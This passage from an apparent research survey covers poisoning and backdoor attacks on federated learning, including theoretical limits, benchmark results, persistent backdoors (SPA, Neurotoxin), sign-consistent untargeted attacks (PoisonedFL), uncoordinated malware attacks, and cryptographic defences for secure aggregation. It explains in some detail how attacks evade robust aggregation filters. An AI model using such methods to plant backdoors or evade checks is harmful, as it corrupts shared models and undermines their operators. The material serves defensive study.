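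In a third case, two of the three clients at +1 may be attackers who copied the other one, as in what Zhang and colleagues call the mimic attack. The honest updates are then +1, −1 and −1, with an average of −1/3. All three cases produce the same five numbers, so no rule that uses only the updates can distinguish them. A server designed to minimize its worst-case error would choose 1/3, halfway between the highest and lowest possible honest averages, and could still be wrong by 2/3.

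Only outside information can settle the question. The staff of a hospital alliance can phone the two hospitals and ask about their patients. The operator of a phone keyboard cannot do this, but may have its own clean dataset or a record of how each client behaved in earlier rounds.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this argument into a general limit. They describe the disagreement among honest clients with two numbers, G and B. At every possible model, the honest clients must satisfy

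average of ‖client's gradient − average gradient‖² ≤ G² + B² × ‖average gradient‖²

G limits the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero, and B limits how fast the disagreement grows with the average gradient. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and half the honest clients have gradient θ while the other half always have gradient 0. The average gradient is θ/2, and every client's gradient differs from it by θ/2. The disagreement and the average gradient are therefore equal in size, so B = 1 and G = 0. Earlier theory assumed a fixed limit on disagreement, but this example has no such limit because θ can be arbitrarily large.

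They proved that no training method can give a useful guarantee unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

With B = 0 this is the familiar limit of one half. With B = 1 the attackers must be fewer than a third of the clients, with B = 2 fewer than a sixth, and with B = 3 fewer than one in eleven. Below the limit, for losses of steepness μ, the worst-case error is still at least

(1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

With 10 attackers among 100 clients, the middle factor is 0.125 when B² = 0, 0.25 when B² = 4, and 1 when B² = 7. It grows without limit as B² approaches 8.

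The proof again compares two cases that the server can't tell apart. In one, a group of f clients with unusual data is malicious, and in the other, f of the remaining clients are. When the share of attackers reaches 1/(2 + B²), the best models for the two cases can be arbitrarily far apart even though disagreement stays within the limit.

This limit applies to the best possible rule, and real rules fall short of it. Allouah and colleagues rate a rule by a coefficient κ: the squared error of its output must be at most κ times the spread of the honest updates. The best possible κ is f/(n − 2f), or 1/3 for 25 clients with five attackers. For a slightly modified Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)), which is 8 here. Allouah and colleagues' convergence proof needs κB² < 1, so with that value it covers Krum only when B is below about 0.35. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which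 averages each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule, lowers κ to the best possible order but not to the exact optimum, so some of the tolerance for attackers is still lost.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, ten honest clients each held images of only one digit, while one to nine attackers reversed the sign of their updates. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and a fourth rule all failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, even with nearest-neighbour mixing. One digit per client is an extreme case, but the result explains why defences can fail in experiments with fewer than 50% attackers, even though the older theory seemed to allow that many.

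### The FLPoison benchmark

Most defence papers test a new rule against a few attacks chosen by its designers. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, FLPoison, ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, with two training algorithms and two levels of heterogeneity, for a total of 2,040 combinations. In one algorithm each client sends a single gradient per round, and in the other it trains for several steps before sending an update. In the heterogeneous case, clients had unequal mixes of the classes.

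The table gives the average accuracy under the model-poisoning attacks. The two middle columns are for the single-gradient algorithm, and the other two average over both algorithms and both levels of heterogeneity.

| Rule | MNIST digits, all settings | MNIST, similar client data | MNIST, heterogeneous data | CIFAR-10 photographs, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.2% |
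| Krum | 58.4% | 70.4% | 45.5% | 60.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 72.6% | 39.8% | 61.8% |
| Median | 72.5% | 91.9% | 52.3% | 68.8% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.4% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 95.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 95.4% | 88.3% | 72.0% |

On the digits, Krum and the trimmed mean did worse on average than no defence at all. The averages cover both strong and weak attacks, so a rule that does poorly overall may still be a good choice against a particular attack. Some of the attacks were designed against Krum, and it can fail badly against those. Cao and colleagues found that an attack optimised against Krum raised its error on digits from 10% to 90%.

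The median scores 91.9% when clients have similar data but loses almost 40 points when they don't. Every defence did worse against model poisoning on heterogeneous data. Averaged over both datasets, only FLTrust reached about 80% there, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that hardly any robust defence exists for that setting. The mimic attack was mild on the digits, where average accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 95.1% with no attack. Much of the loss probably comes from attacks that are harder to detect when honest updates vary more, and some from how the filters treat honest clients.

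The ranking changes for label flipping and backdoors. On the digits, the average attack success rate was 76.7% with the plain mean and 75.6% with norm clipping, so clipping barely helped against updates of ordinary length. Krum, which did badly above, cut the rate to 29.1%, and FLTrust cut it to 18.8%. An operator who tests rules against only one of these families of attack could easily choose the wrong rule.

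FLTrust did best overall, but the benchmark gave it favourable conditions. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of its success to the server's model being trained on data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Cao and colleagues found that the method works well as long as the clean dataset doesn't differ too much from the clients' combined data. Anyone can collect 100 suitable examples of handwritten digits, but for a phone keyboard the server would need a clean sample of the private messages that federated learning is supposed to leave on people's phones. In a hospital network, one centre might supply the clean dataset, but the server would then compare every other centre's updates with an update trained on that one centre's patients.

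Attackers can also target the clean dataset. Anyone who corrupts it controls the standard the server uses to evaluate every client, so the operator has to protect it as carefully as any fixed training set. But it is small enough to check by hand.

### A filter based on compression

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses compression to look for attackers. Its method, CRAFT, uses lossy compression, which discards some detail but keeps the error within a set limit. How much this compression changes an update depends on the pattern of the update's values as well as its magnitude. An attacker's update may therefore compress differently from honest ones even if it lies at a normal distance from them.

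The server decompresses the updates it receives, puts them on a common scale, and recompresses them itself so that clients can't misreport the result. It then records five measurements for each update, including the error that compression introduced, the change in direction and the reduction in size. Clients whose measurements are close to the majority's get a high weight, and the weight falls gradually with distance. The server uses the weighted median of each parameter as the final update. The method doesn't require knowing how many attackers there are.

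Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT with nine malicious clients out of 25, using six attacks on each of three datasets. It had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 settings and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best existing rule in the other 11. An operator rarely knows which attack to expect, so a rule that stays close to the best across different attacks is useful. But all the clients in these tests had the same kind of data, and CRAFT assumes that honest clients are the majority and produce similar measurements. Honest clients with unusual data could produce unusual measurements. CRAFT may make it harder for attackers to hide in noise, but it does not solve the problem in the example with five clients.

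### What filtering costs honest minorities

Suppose again that the five clients sending +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1 are all honest, that the model starts at zero, and that each client's update is also the parameter value that best suits its data. Let each client's error be the squared distance between the model's parameter and that value. With the plain mean, the three majority clients have an error of 0.64 each and the other two have 1.44 each, for a total of 4.8. With the median, the majority has no error and the other two have 4 each, for a total of 8. The robust rule therefore raises the total error and puts all of it on the minority, even though there is no attack.

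The benchmark suggests that the loss can be large in real training. Label flipping and backdoors barely reduce overall accuracy on the digits. With single-gradient training and heterogeneous data, the plain mean averaged 94.7% accuracy under these attacks. In the same setting, Krum scored 75.7%, the median 74.9% and FLTrust 89.5%. Those three rules all scored above 94% when clients had similar data. Since the plain mean faced the same attacks, most of the drop must come from how the rules handled honest updates. The figures don't show which clients lost accuracy, and an overall average could hide the problem if the affected group were small, such as phone-keyboard users who speak a minority language.

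Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, argue that existing filters often discard a considerable number of useful honest updates because client data differ, and that the shared model generalises less well as a result. Their own method needs a few clients that the server knows to be honest. It reduces each update to two numbers, using the two directions in which the updates vary most, and groups updates that lie close together. A small generator then adds artificial points at the edge of the honest group, so that an honest update just outside it is close enough to join when the server repeats the grouping.

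This approach should help clients that are somewhat unusual, and the known honest clients make the server less likely to mistake a tight group of attackers for the honest group. It relies on the observation that malicious updates generally differ more from honest ones than honest ones differ from each other. This pattern may not hold if a hospital has very rare patients or an attacker copies an honest client.

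Another response is personalised federated learning, in which each client trains its own model with a penalty for differing from the shared one. The server can then keep its strict filter. Suppose a client's data favour −1, while the median has set the shared parameter to +1. If the client minimises (w + 1)² + λ(w − 1)² with λ = 0.25, it gets w = −0.6. Its error, (w + 1)², is 0.16, compared with 4 if it used the shared parameter.

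The same penalty also exposes the client to poisoning. If an attacker gets past the filter and moves the shared parameter to 20, this client's parameter settles at 3.2. A smaller λ would reduce the damage, but the client would also learn less from the others. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed in 2022 that one client could use false data to steer the shared model in this kind of system, so personalisation doesn't remove the need for a robust rule.

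Personal models also help only clients with enough data to train them. A cancer centre with 500 cases of a rare tumour can adapt its own model to them. Another centre seeing its first case has to rely on the shared model, which will have learned nothing from those 500 cases if the server rejected the updates trained on them as outliers.

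## Attacks over many rounds and under realistic conditions

A filter checks the updates from one round, but training usually lasts hundreds or thousands of rounds. In cross-device training, a malicious client can act only when the server happens to select it, so an attack's effect has to last through the rounds with only honest clients.

### How often an attacker takes part

Suppose an attacker controls 5 of 100 clients, and the server draws 10 different clients at random each round. A round is free of attackers only if all five are among the 90 clients that the server leaves out. The probability of this is

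(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.584

so 41.6% of rounds include at least one attacker. The chance that five given rounds in a row all include one is 0.416⁵, or 1.2%. But a long training run offers many chances for such a streak. In 1,000 rounds there should be about seven streaks of five or more, although the attacker can't choose when they happen.

Many published attacks assume that malicious clients can take part in several consecutive rounds of their choice. Chen and colleagues call this almost impossible, and put the chance of a five-round attack at 0.001% when the server picks 10% of the clients each round. Their figure is 0.1⁵, the chance that the server picks a particular client five times in a row. If the attacker controls five clients and needs the server to pick at least one of them each round, the chance is more than a thousand times higher.

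They also calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 clients to get at least four of the ten places in 99% of rounds. That number applies if the server can draw the same client twice in one round. If it draws ten different clients, 69 are enough. Either way, an attacker with only a few clients can't count on getting several of them into the same round.

Attackers take part far less often in a large population. If the server draws 50 clients per round, about one round in 20 includes an attacker when 0.1% of all clients are malicious, and about one in 200 when 0.01% are. Drawing more clients makes these rounds more frequent but also dilutes each malicious update, so the average share of malicious updates stays the same.

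### Why backdoors fade and why some last

Suppose training on clean data moves a parameter toward 1, and each honest round closes 10% of the remaining distance. An attacker pushes the parameter to 3 and then stops attacking. After 10 honest rounds the parameter has fallen to 1.70, and after 44 it has fallen to 1.02.

Now suppose the attacker returns at random, taking part in a share p of the rounds and adding a to the parameter each time, while honest training removes a share r of the displacement in every round. On average, the displacement settles at

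p × a / r

The displacement is 0.83 when p = 0.416, a = 0.2 and r = 0.1, but only 0.01 with one attack every 200 rounds. An attacker who is rarely selected can compensate by finding changes that honest training hardly reverses, because the displacement grows without limit as r approaches zero.

In a neural network, a backdoor can fade immediately. *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* warns that averaging with honest updates might overwrite a backdoor in the same round the attacker submits it. The Neurotoxin attack tries to avoid this by using parts of the network that honest training changes little. Rare-input backdoors have a similar advantage.

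*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested durability by removing all malicious clients after 400 rounds and continuing training with honest ones. The clients had heterogeneous CIFAR-10 images, and the server used the FLAME defence. The success rates of two other attacks, BadNets and Neurotoxin, gradually declined. The paper's own attack, which keeps adjusting the trigger during training and separates the backdoor from the main task, remained highly successful.

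An attacker can also make a backdoor last by having honest clients' training reinforce it. *SPA* (2025) describes an attack that makes the network's internal features for a triggered image resemble those of the target class. If the target class is "dog", a triggered picture of a cat produces nearly the same features as a picture of a dog. Honest clients keep training the model to classify those features as "dog", which also reinforces the backdoor.

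In the durability test, three malicious clients attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, still taking part only when randomly selected. The backdoor's success rate then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds, until about the end of the run. The server used no defence, so the result shows only that averaging in honest clients' updates didn't remove the backdoor.

Attacking less often lowers the peak success rate. Under FedAvg, *STAIN-FL* (2026) found an average peak of 77.1% for continuous attacks and 56.7% for sparse ones. With FedProx, which penalises clients for moving far from the shared model, the peaks were 72.6% and 54.2%. Afterwards, a backdoor could settle at a lower success rate without disappearing, so a stable success rate over many rounds doesn't mean that a model is clean. A single client may be enough for a lasting attack. *DOPA* (2025) reports a one-client backdoor with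 a success rate close to 100% throughout 2,000 rounds against FoolsGold, and one that remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds against the trimmed mean.

In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) tested untargeted attacks on several kinds of model and found the most harm when attackers were active throughout training or in its later rounds. This fits the toy model, because a late attack leaves honest clients less time to undo it. An operator could restrict the final rounds of training to trusted clients. That should help against attacks whose effects fade, but a backdoor like the one in *SPA* would probably survive it.

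### Small pushes that add up

An untargeted attacker can also overcome a filter by repeating a push that is harmless in any one round. The final model is the starting model plus the sum of every round's combined update, so the repeated pushes can add up and do damage.

Suppose each push that gets past the filter moves a parameter by c. After 1,000 rounds, pushes in a constant direction add up to 1,000c. If the direction reverses between rounds with probability f, most of the movement cancels, and the typical total over T rounds is about

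c × √(T × (1 − f)/f)

For 1,000 rounds, this is 95c if f is 10% and 39c if f is 40%. The formula ignores the effect of honest training, which reduces all these totals.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how often two existing attacks reverse the direction in which they push a model's parameters. They trained a model on handwritten digits with the trimmed mean as the defence. The MPAF attack always reversed direction on more than 35% of the parameters from one round to the next. The Fang attack reversed direction on about 10% during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error was high, and on more than 40% in about the last 1,500 rounds, when the model recovered. Each update was designed to do as much damage as possible in its own round, but updates from different rounds counteracted each other.

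Xie and colleagues' attack, PoisonedFL, randomly assigns each parameter a direction, up or down, and pushes it that way throughout training. A large enough move in a random direction ruins a neural network, so the attacker needs neither training data nor knowledge of the honest updates.

The attacker still has to avoid the filter, and the server unintentionally helps by sending the current model to every selected client. The attacker can compare successive models and count how many parameters have moved in the chosen direction. If the count is no higher than expected by chance, the server is probably rejecting the malicious updates, so the attacker makes them smaller. The attacker can therefore adapt to a defence without knowing which one it is.

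In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, and the server selected 10% of the clients in each round. On average, about 24 of the 144 clients in a round were fake, so the model had no long gaps between attacks in which to recover. They tested nine aggregation methods, including plain FedAvg, on five datasets. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the final model performed about as well as random guessing or worse.

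A server could look for clients whose updates have the same pattern of signs in every round, since honest clients' updates needn't. Xie and colleagues tried this defence, then adapted the attack by having the fake clients reverse a small random portion of the signs in each round. This made the attack only slightly less effective.

### Comparing a client with its own past

When a server can't tell from one round whether an unusual client is malicious, a record of earlier rounds may help. A hospital with unusual patients should send unusual updates every round, so a server that compares the hospital's updates with its earlier ones needn't penalise it for differing from other clients.

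FLDetector is a defence that flags clients whose updates break their earlier pattern. An honest client computes all its updates from the same local data, so they should follow a fairly consistent pattern as the shared model changes. PoisonedFL avoids detection because its updates are consistent too. A client that has been malicious since its first round may never show the change in behaviour that FLDetector detects.

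A simpler version of the method appears in Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*. For each client, the server keeps a moving average of its updates:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current update

It then computes the cosine of the angle between the new average and the current update, and treats low values as suspicious. Suppose β = 0.5 and a client's old average is (1, 0). If the client sends (1, 0.2), the new average is (1, 0.1) and the cosine is above 0.99. If it sends a poisoned update of (0, 1), the new average is (0.5, 0.5) and the cosine falls to 0.71. But if the client had also sent (0, 1) in every earlier round, the cosine would be 1.

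STAR-FL combines this check with two others. The server groups the updates of each round and suspects the group whose members resemble each other most. For each parameter, it also counts how many of the remaining updates are positive and how many negative. If the counts are nearly equal, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction from the average.

Tabassum and Wu tested the full system with 20 clients, 30% of them malicious. On images of clothing, the backdoor's success rate was 100% with FedAvg and 3.6% with STAR-FL. On CIFAR-10, it was 77.5% with FedAvg and 4.1% with STAR-FL, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 78.1% to 72.6%. STAR-FL was again less effective on heterogeneous data, and in the most uneven setting the backdoor's success rate on the clothing images rose to 20.1%.

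It is hard to tell how much of this protection comes from the history check. With 10% malicious clients, the attack success rate was 1.9% on clothing and 6.5% on CIFAR-10 with the history check alone, and 1.3% and 4.7% with sign counting alone. The basic attack also favoured the history check, because the malicious clients poisoned their data only every third round, so their behaviour kept changing. However, the full system held up against a version that attacked in every round.

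Other defences turn a client's record into a trust score that determines its weight in the average. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025), every client starts with full trust. The server lowers the score after suspicious updates and raises it after useful ones, using a learned policy to choose the adjustments. Accumulating evidence over many rounds helps little if each round provides almost no useful evidence. In a test with ten clients, two of them malicious, the backdoor still succeeded 41% of the time after 50 rounds. The server's ability to tell malicious from honest clients scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

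History also builds up slowly in cross-device training. If the server draws 500 of 50,000 clients per round, each client takes part about ten times in 1,000 rounds. With a million clients, most would take part once or never. The method suits a hospital network better, since every member sends an update every round.

### Clients that leave and come back

A server can use a client's history only if it recognises the client. In STAR-FL, every history starts at zero, so a new client's average is a scaled-down copy of its first update. The cosine between them is 1, the highest possible value, whatever the update contains. A client removed for poisoning can therefore return under a new name and look perfectly consistent, and in Palit's system it would return with full trust.

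*Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2025) calls these attackers reconnecting malicious clients. It proposes that every client prove its identity cryptographically before joining, using a scheme that needs no traditional certificate authority. In its experiments, the scheme stopped detected attackers from rejoining. The protection depends on how the system issues identities, because a banned attacker who can easily get a new identity can rejoin.

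The server could also give newcomers a low weight until they have built up a record. This makes a new identity less valuable, but it also penalises honest newcomers, and in a large population nearly every client is a newcomer. A patient attacker could also build up a good record before attacking. The hospital alliance has neither problem, because a cancer centre can't easily rejoin under a new identity.

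### How many devices could an attacker control?

Most research on untargeted attacks assumes that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that these percentages are unrealistic for cross-device systems. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, had around a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to make up 25% of its clients.

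They consider it realistic for an attacker to control up to 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the training software on each device. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. At their estimate of about $25 per device, the phones alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to bypass the phones' security, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do all this could probably make more money by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

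Shejwalkar and colleagues then measured how attacks at these levels affect plain averaging, using handwritten characters (FEMNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and shopping records (Purchase).

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

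They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. The data-poisoning results support this, but it is hard to reconcile with a ten-point loss caused by one client in 10,000. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With robust rules, even 1% of malicious clients reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, and norm clipping protected the model as well as more complicated methods did. Limiting how much data each client can contribute was also very effective against data poisoning.

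Shejwalkar et al. (2022) found data poisoning completely ineffective in cross-silo systems, even against plain averaging. They didn't consider model poisoning a major risk there, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software, but this is a judgement about institutions that simulations can't test.

These conclusions cover only untargeted attacks and assume that the operator can keep out fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker can run many simulated phones on a laptop, which would make the price of real phones irrelevant. The realistic number of malicious clients therefore depends mostly on how well the operator verifies devices, which varies between systems.

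Even a modest loss of accuracy can matter to an operator. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without an attack. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed for this situation, which gradually moves the model to an accuracy the attacker has chosen, for example 10% below normal, and holds it there. The attacker could be a competitor who wants the product to seem mediocre. However, the paper's tests by default gave the attacker 10% of the clients, a hundred times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

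### Backdoors under random selection

Chen and colleagues tested how well six backdoor attacks work when the attacker has fewer advantages. They simulated 100 clients, of which 1 to 10 were malicious, and the server drew 10 at random each round. The clients had heterogeneous data, and their devices differed in speed and reliability. Malicious clients couldn't see honest updates, and the server used plain FedAvg with no defence. For comparison, they ran the same attacks in an idealised setting with evenly distributed data and reliable devices.

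A backdoor's success rate can change sharply from one round to the next. If it alternates between 95% and 15%, measuring only the final round might give either number. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged the rate over the last 10% of rounds and also reported how much it varied.

In the idealised setting, several attacks had success rates close to 100% on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended much more on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, rare-input backdoors remained effective, while split triggers, model replacement and Neurotoxin had much lower success rates. Model replacement's weakness isn't surprising, because it relies on scaling up an update, which the practical rules exclude.

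Adding malicious clients didn't always make an attack stronger. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, the split trigger reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients but did worse at others. Accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that share, so an operator would probably have noticed the attack.

The results were less reassuring for images and text, where several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles. The text attacks also reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, which makes them harder to notice. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimate the risk of poisoning, but the risk on these tasks remains considerable.

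The practical setting used by Chen and colleagues still favors the attacker. One malicious client among 100 takes part in about 200 of the 2,000 rounds in the image experiments, far more often than a single phone in a population of millions would. The setting is closer to a company with 100 connected machines. Chen and colleagues left out their results for untargeted attacks because these were incomplete, so their experiments can't show whether Shejwalkar and colleagues were right about such attacks.

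### Attacks without coordination

Coordinating many infected devices is difficult and increases the risk of discovery. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested whether an untargeted attack can work without coordination. In its scenario, malware infects many devices, and each device then poisons its own updates without contacting the others or the attacker.

An infected device computes an honest update from its own data, then adds a push in the opposite direction. It is hard to choose a size that does damage without being detected, because the device doesn't have access to the other clients' updates. It estimates the normal range from how far the shared model moved in earlier rounds. The infected devices all run the same program, and honest updates tend to point in similar directions, so the pushes reinforce one another without any communication.

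With 20% malicious clients, the attack lowered plain FedAvg's accuracy on handwritten digits by 81 points, from about 95%. The losses were about 79 points with FLAME, 15 with the trimmed mean, 12 with the median and 7 with FLTrust. Several of the newer defences, including FLAME, already failed with 5% malicious clients. FLTrust was the most reliable defence across all the attacks, but it again depended on a representative clean dataset. On Purchase, a more biased clean dataset lowered its accuracy from 73.9% to 61.9%.

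Mouri and colleagues reject the view that plain FedAvg is enough to protect real systems. The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions about how many clients are malicious.

| Study | Attack | Malicious clients | Clients and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Untargeted | Up to 1% | 1,000 to 34,000 in cross-device tests, with 25 to 50 per round |
| Chen and colleagues | Backdoors | 1% to 10% | 100, with 10 per round |
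| Xie and colleagues | Untargeted, with fake clients | 240 fake clients added to 1,200 genuine ones | 10% per round |
| Mouri and colleagues | Untargeted, without coordination | 20% by default, 1% to 30% in some tests | All clients every round in most tests, 1% of 50,000 in the cross-device test |

In the test with 50,000 clients, the server drew 500 per round, so each round included about 100 malicious clients. If only 0.01% of all clients had been malicious, there would have been five attackers, and about 95% of rounds would have included none of them. The two groups' experiments hardly overlap, so both sets of results can be correct.

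Removing the need for coordination makes an attack easier to run, but the attacker still has to infect the devices. Infecting 5% of them means 50 million phones for an app with a billion installations, but only ten clients in a system of 200, which malware or a corrupted software update could plausibly reach. Clients in most of these tests also had similar data, and the attack did less damage as their data became less alike, partly because the model was less accurate to begin with. Some of the defences that Mouri and colleagues broke include a form of clipping, but they didn't test plain norm clipping, the low-compute defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend.

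### What deployed systems use

The defences available to an operator depend partly on the software. Of the 14 federated platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, only IBM FL, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower list a defence against poisoning. All three offer Krum, and FederatedScope and Flower also offer Bulyan. Chen and colleagues class eight of the platforms as suitable for real deployments, but only IBM FL and FederatedScope in that group list a defence. They attribute the low uptake to complexity, computing demands and the need for extra infrastructure.

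The survey probably understates the protection these platforms can provide. Twelve of the 14 list differential privacy, which in federated learning normally involves clipping before adding noise. Depending on the implementation, this privacy feature may also give operators the benefit of norm clipping. Operators can also write their own aggregation rules, and a platform's feature list doesn't show which features a particular company has switched on.

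All the attack results above come from simulations. Chen and colleagues name no poisoning attack on a deployed federated system, and the attack on Gboard that Mouri and colleagues describe is hypothetical. They cite real malware, including Triada and Joker on Android phones, as evidence that attackers can secretly control devices, but none of their examples involves poisoning a federated model. The attacks on Gmail's spam filter were also real, but that filter wasn't a federated system.

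## Checking updates that privacy protection hides

Krum, the median and a client's track record all require the server to read each update. Many federated systems deliberately prevent this, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstruct a client's private training data from its gradients. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to protect clients from such attacks, showing the server only the sum of their updates.

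### How masks hide an update

Bonawitz and colleagues introduced secure aggregation for federated learning in 2017. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server doesn't know. One client in the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel when the server adds up what it receives.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 20 for one parameter. A and B share the mask 47, A and C share 81, and B and C share 30. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 130 becomes 30 and −14 becomes 86.

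| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 47 + 81 | 30 |
| B | 3 | − 47 + 30 | 86 |
| C | 20 | − 81 − 30 | 9 |

The numbers sent add up to 125, which wraps around to 25, the true sum of the updates. But the server can't tell that C's update is an outlier. If the updates had been 8, 8 and 9, the clients could have sent the same three numbers with different masks. The median of the numbers sent is 30, while the median of the actual updates is 3, and the distances between the numbers sent are equally meaningless. The clients use new masks in every round, so the server's record of what C sent would be a list of random numbers.

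The server knows which clients took part in each round, so it could look for an attacker by comparing the sums of updates from rounds with and without a particular client. But the same comparison could expose an honest client. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan et al., 2025) cites research showing that a server can infer individual clients' data from many such sums unless the system chooses each round's group of clients carefully.

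Real systems use a much larger wrap-around value and a separate mask for every parameter. They also have to handle disconnections, because if C drops out before sending its number, the masks it shared with A and B stay in the sum. Clients therefore give each other pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove those masks.

A malicious client can falsify its masks as well as its update. If C subtracted 31 instead of 30 for the mask it shares with B, the sum would be 24. Lycklama and colleagues point out that the original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct sum, so a server that wants to limit attackers has to check both the masks and the updates.

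### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In RoFL, each client uses one to prove that its update is within a length limit the server has chosen.

The client first commits to every number in its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because the server can't see the number inside and the client can't change it later. RoFL computes the main part of the commitment to a number w as

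gʷ × hʳ

where r is the client's combined mask and g and h are public values, chosen so that nobody can feasibly work back to the exponents. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them, so the server can add up updates without opening any envelope. It then removes the total mask and finds the sum by searching, which is practical because the sum lies in a small range. Each client also sends gʳ, which lets the server check that the masks add up to the total it removes.

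Next, the client proves that every number in its update is within the limit. In the example, with a limit of 5, A and B could do this but C could not. To limit the length of the whole update, the client also commits to the square of each number and proves that the squares add up to less than the limit squared. It still has to prove that each number is small, because the arithmetic wraps around and a large square can count as a small one. If it wraps around at 100, for example, the square of 10 counts as zero.

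*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is a more general system in which clients check each other's proofs. Each client splits its update and proof into pieces and distributes them among the clients, so that no small group can read the update. EIFFeL can enforce any check on a single update that can be written as an arithmetic formula with public settings. This could include comparing an update with a reference that the server publishes, as FLTrust does. EIFFeL can't enforce Krum or the median, because they compare clients with one another.

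### What the proofs cost

Lycklama and colleagues measured computing time and data transfer for updates of 262,000 parameters, which is small for a modern model. Creating a proof took about two and a half minutes on a powerful machine and eight to nine minutes on a weaker one. The server took another 19 to 20 seconds to check each client's proof. Each client sent 51 MB (48 times the size of an unprotected update) when the limit applied to each parameter separately, and 75 MB (72 times) when it applied to the update's overall length.

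Lycklama and colleagues reduced the computation by checking only a random sample of the parameters, chosen after the client has committed to all of them. If at least 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, the chance that a sample of about 3,700 misses them all is less than one in 100 million. Sampling cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. But Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, argue against sampling in general, because an attacker can corrupt a model by making a large change to one or a few parameters. Lycklama and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, though they think such an attack would have to be very sophisticated. Sampling also can't enforce a limit on the update's overall length, since a single oversized number can make the sum of squares wrap around to a small value.

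Bell and colleagues instead reduced the bandwidth by packing many numbers into each encrypted value and committing to the whole update at once. They compared how much data each client sends when there are 1,000 clients, each update has about 262,000 parameters, and up to 5% of clients may cheat or drop out.

| Method | Data sent per client | Can finish a round despite invalid updates |
|---|---|---|
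| No protection | 705 KB | No check |
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 1,030 KB | No check |
| RoFL | More than 51 MB | No |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | Yes |
| ACORN-detect | 1,032 KB | No |
| ACORN-robust | 1,350 KB | Yes |

EIFFeL's overhead grows with the square of the number of clients, so it suits a small hospital network far better than a population of phones. ACORN-detect adds almost no bandwidth to secure aggregation, and a laptop can produce the proof for 250,000 parameters in under 80 seconds. But when the server detects cheating, it can only abandon the round. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that an attacker could stop training altogether by sending one invalid update per round.

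ACORN-robust can identify the cheaters and remove their updates, but this takes many exchanges of messages between the server and the clients. The server has to wait for slow devices in each exchange, and more devices drop out along the way. With 1,000 clients, Ma and colleagues calculate that ACORN-robust usually needs 9 to 13 exchanges, while their system, Armadillo, always needs three. In their simulations, one aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust.

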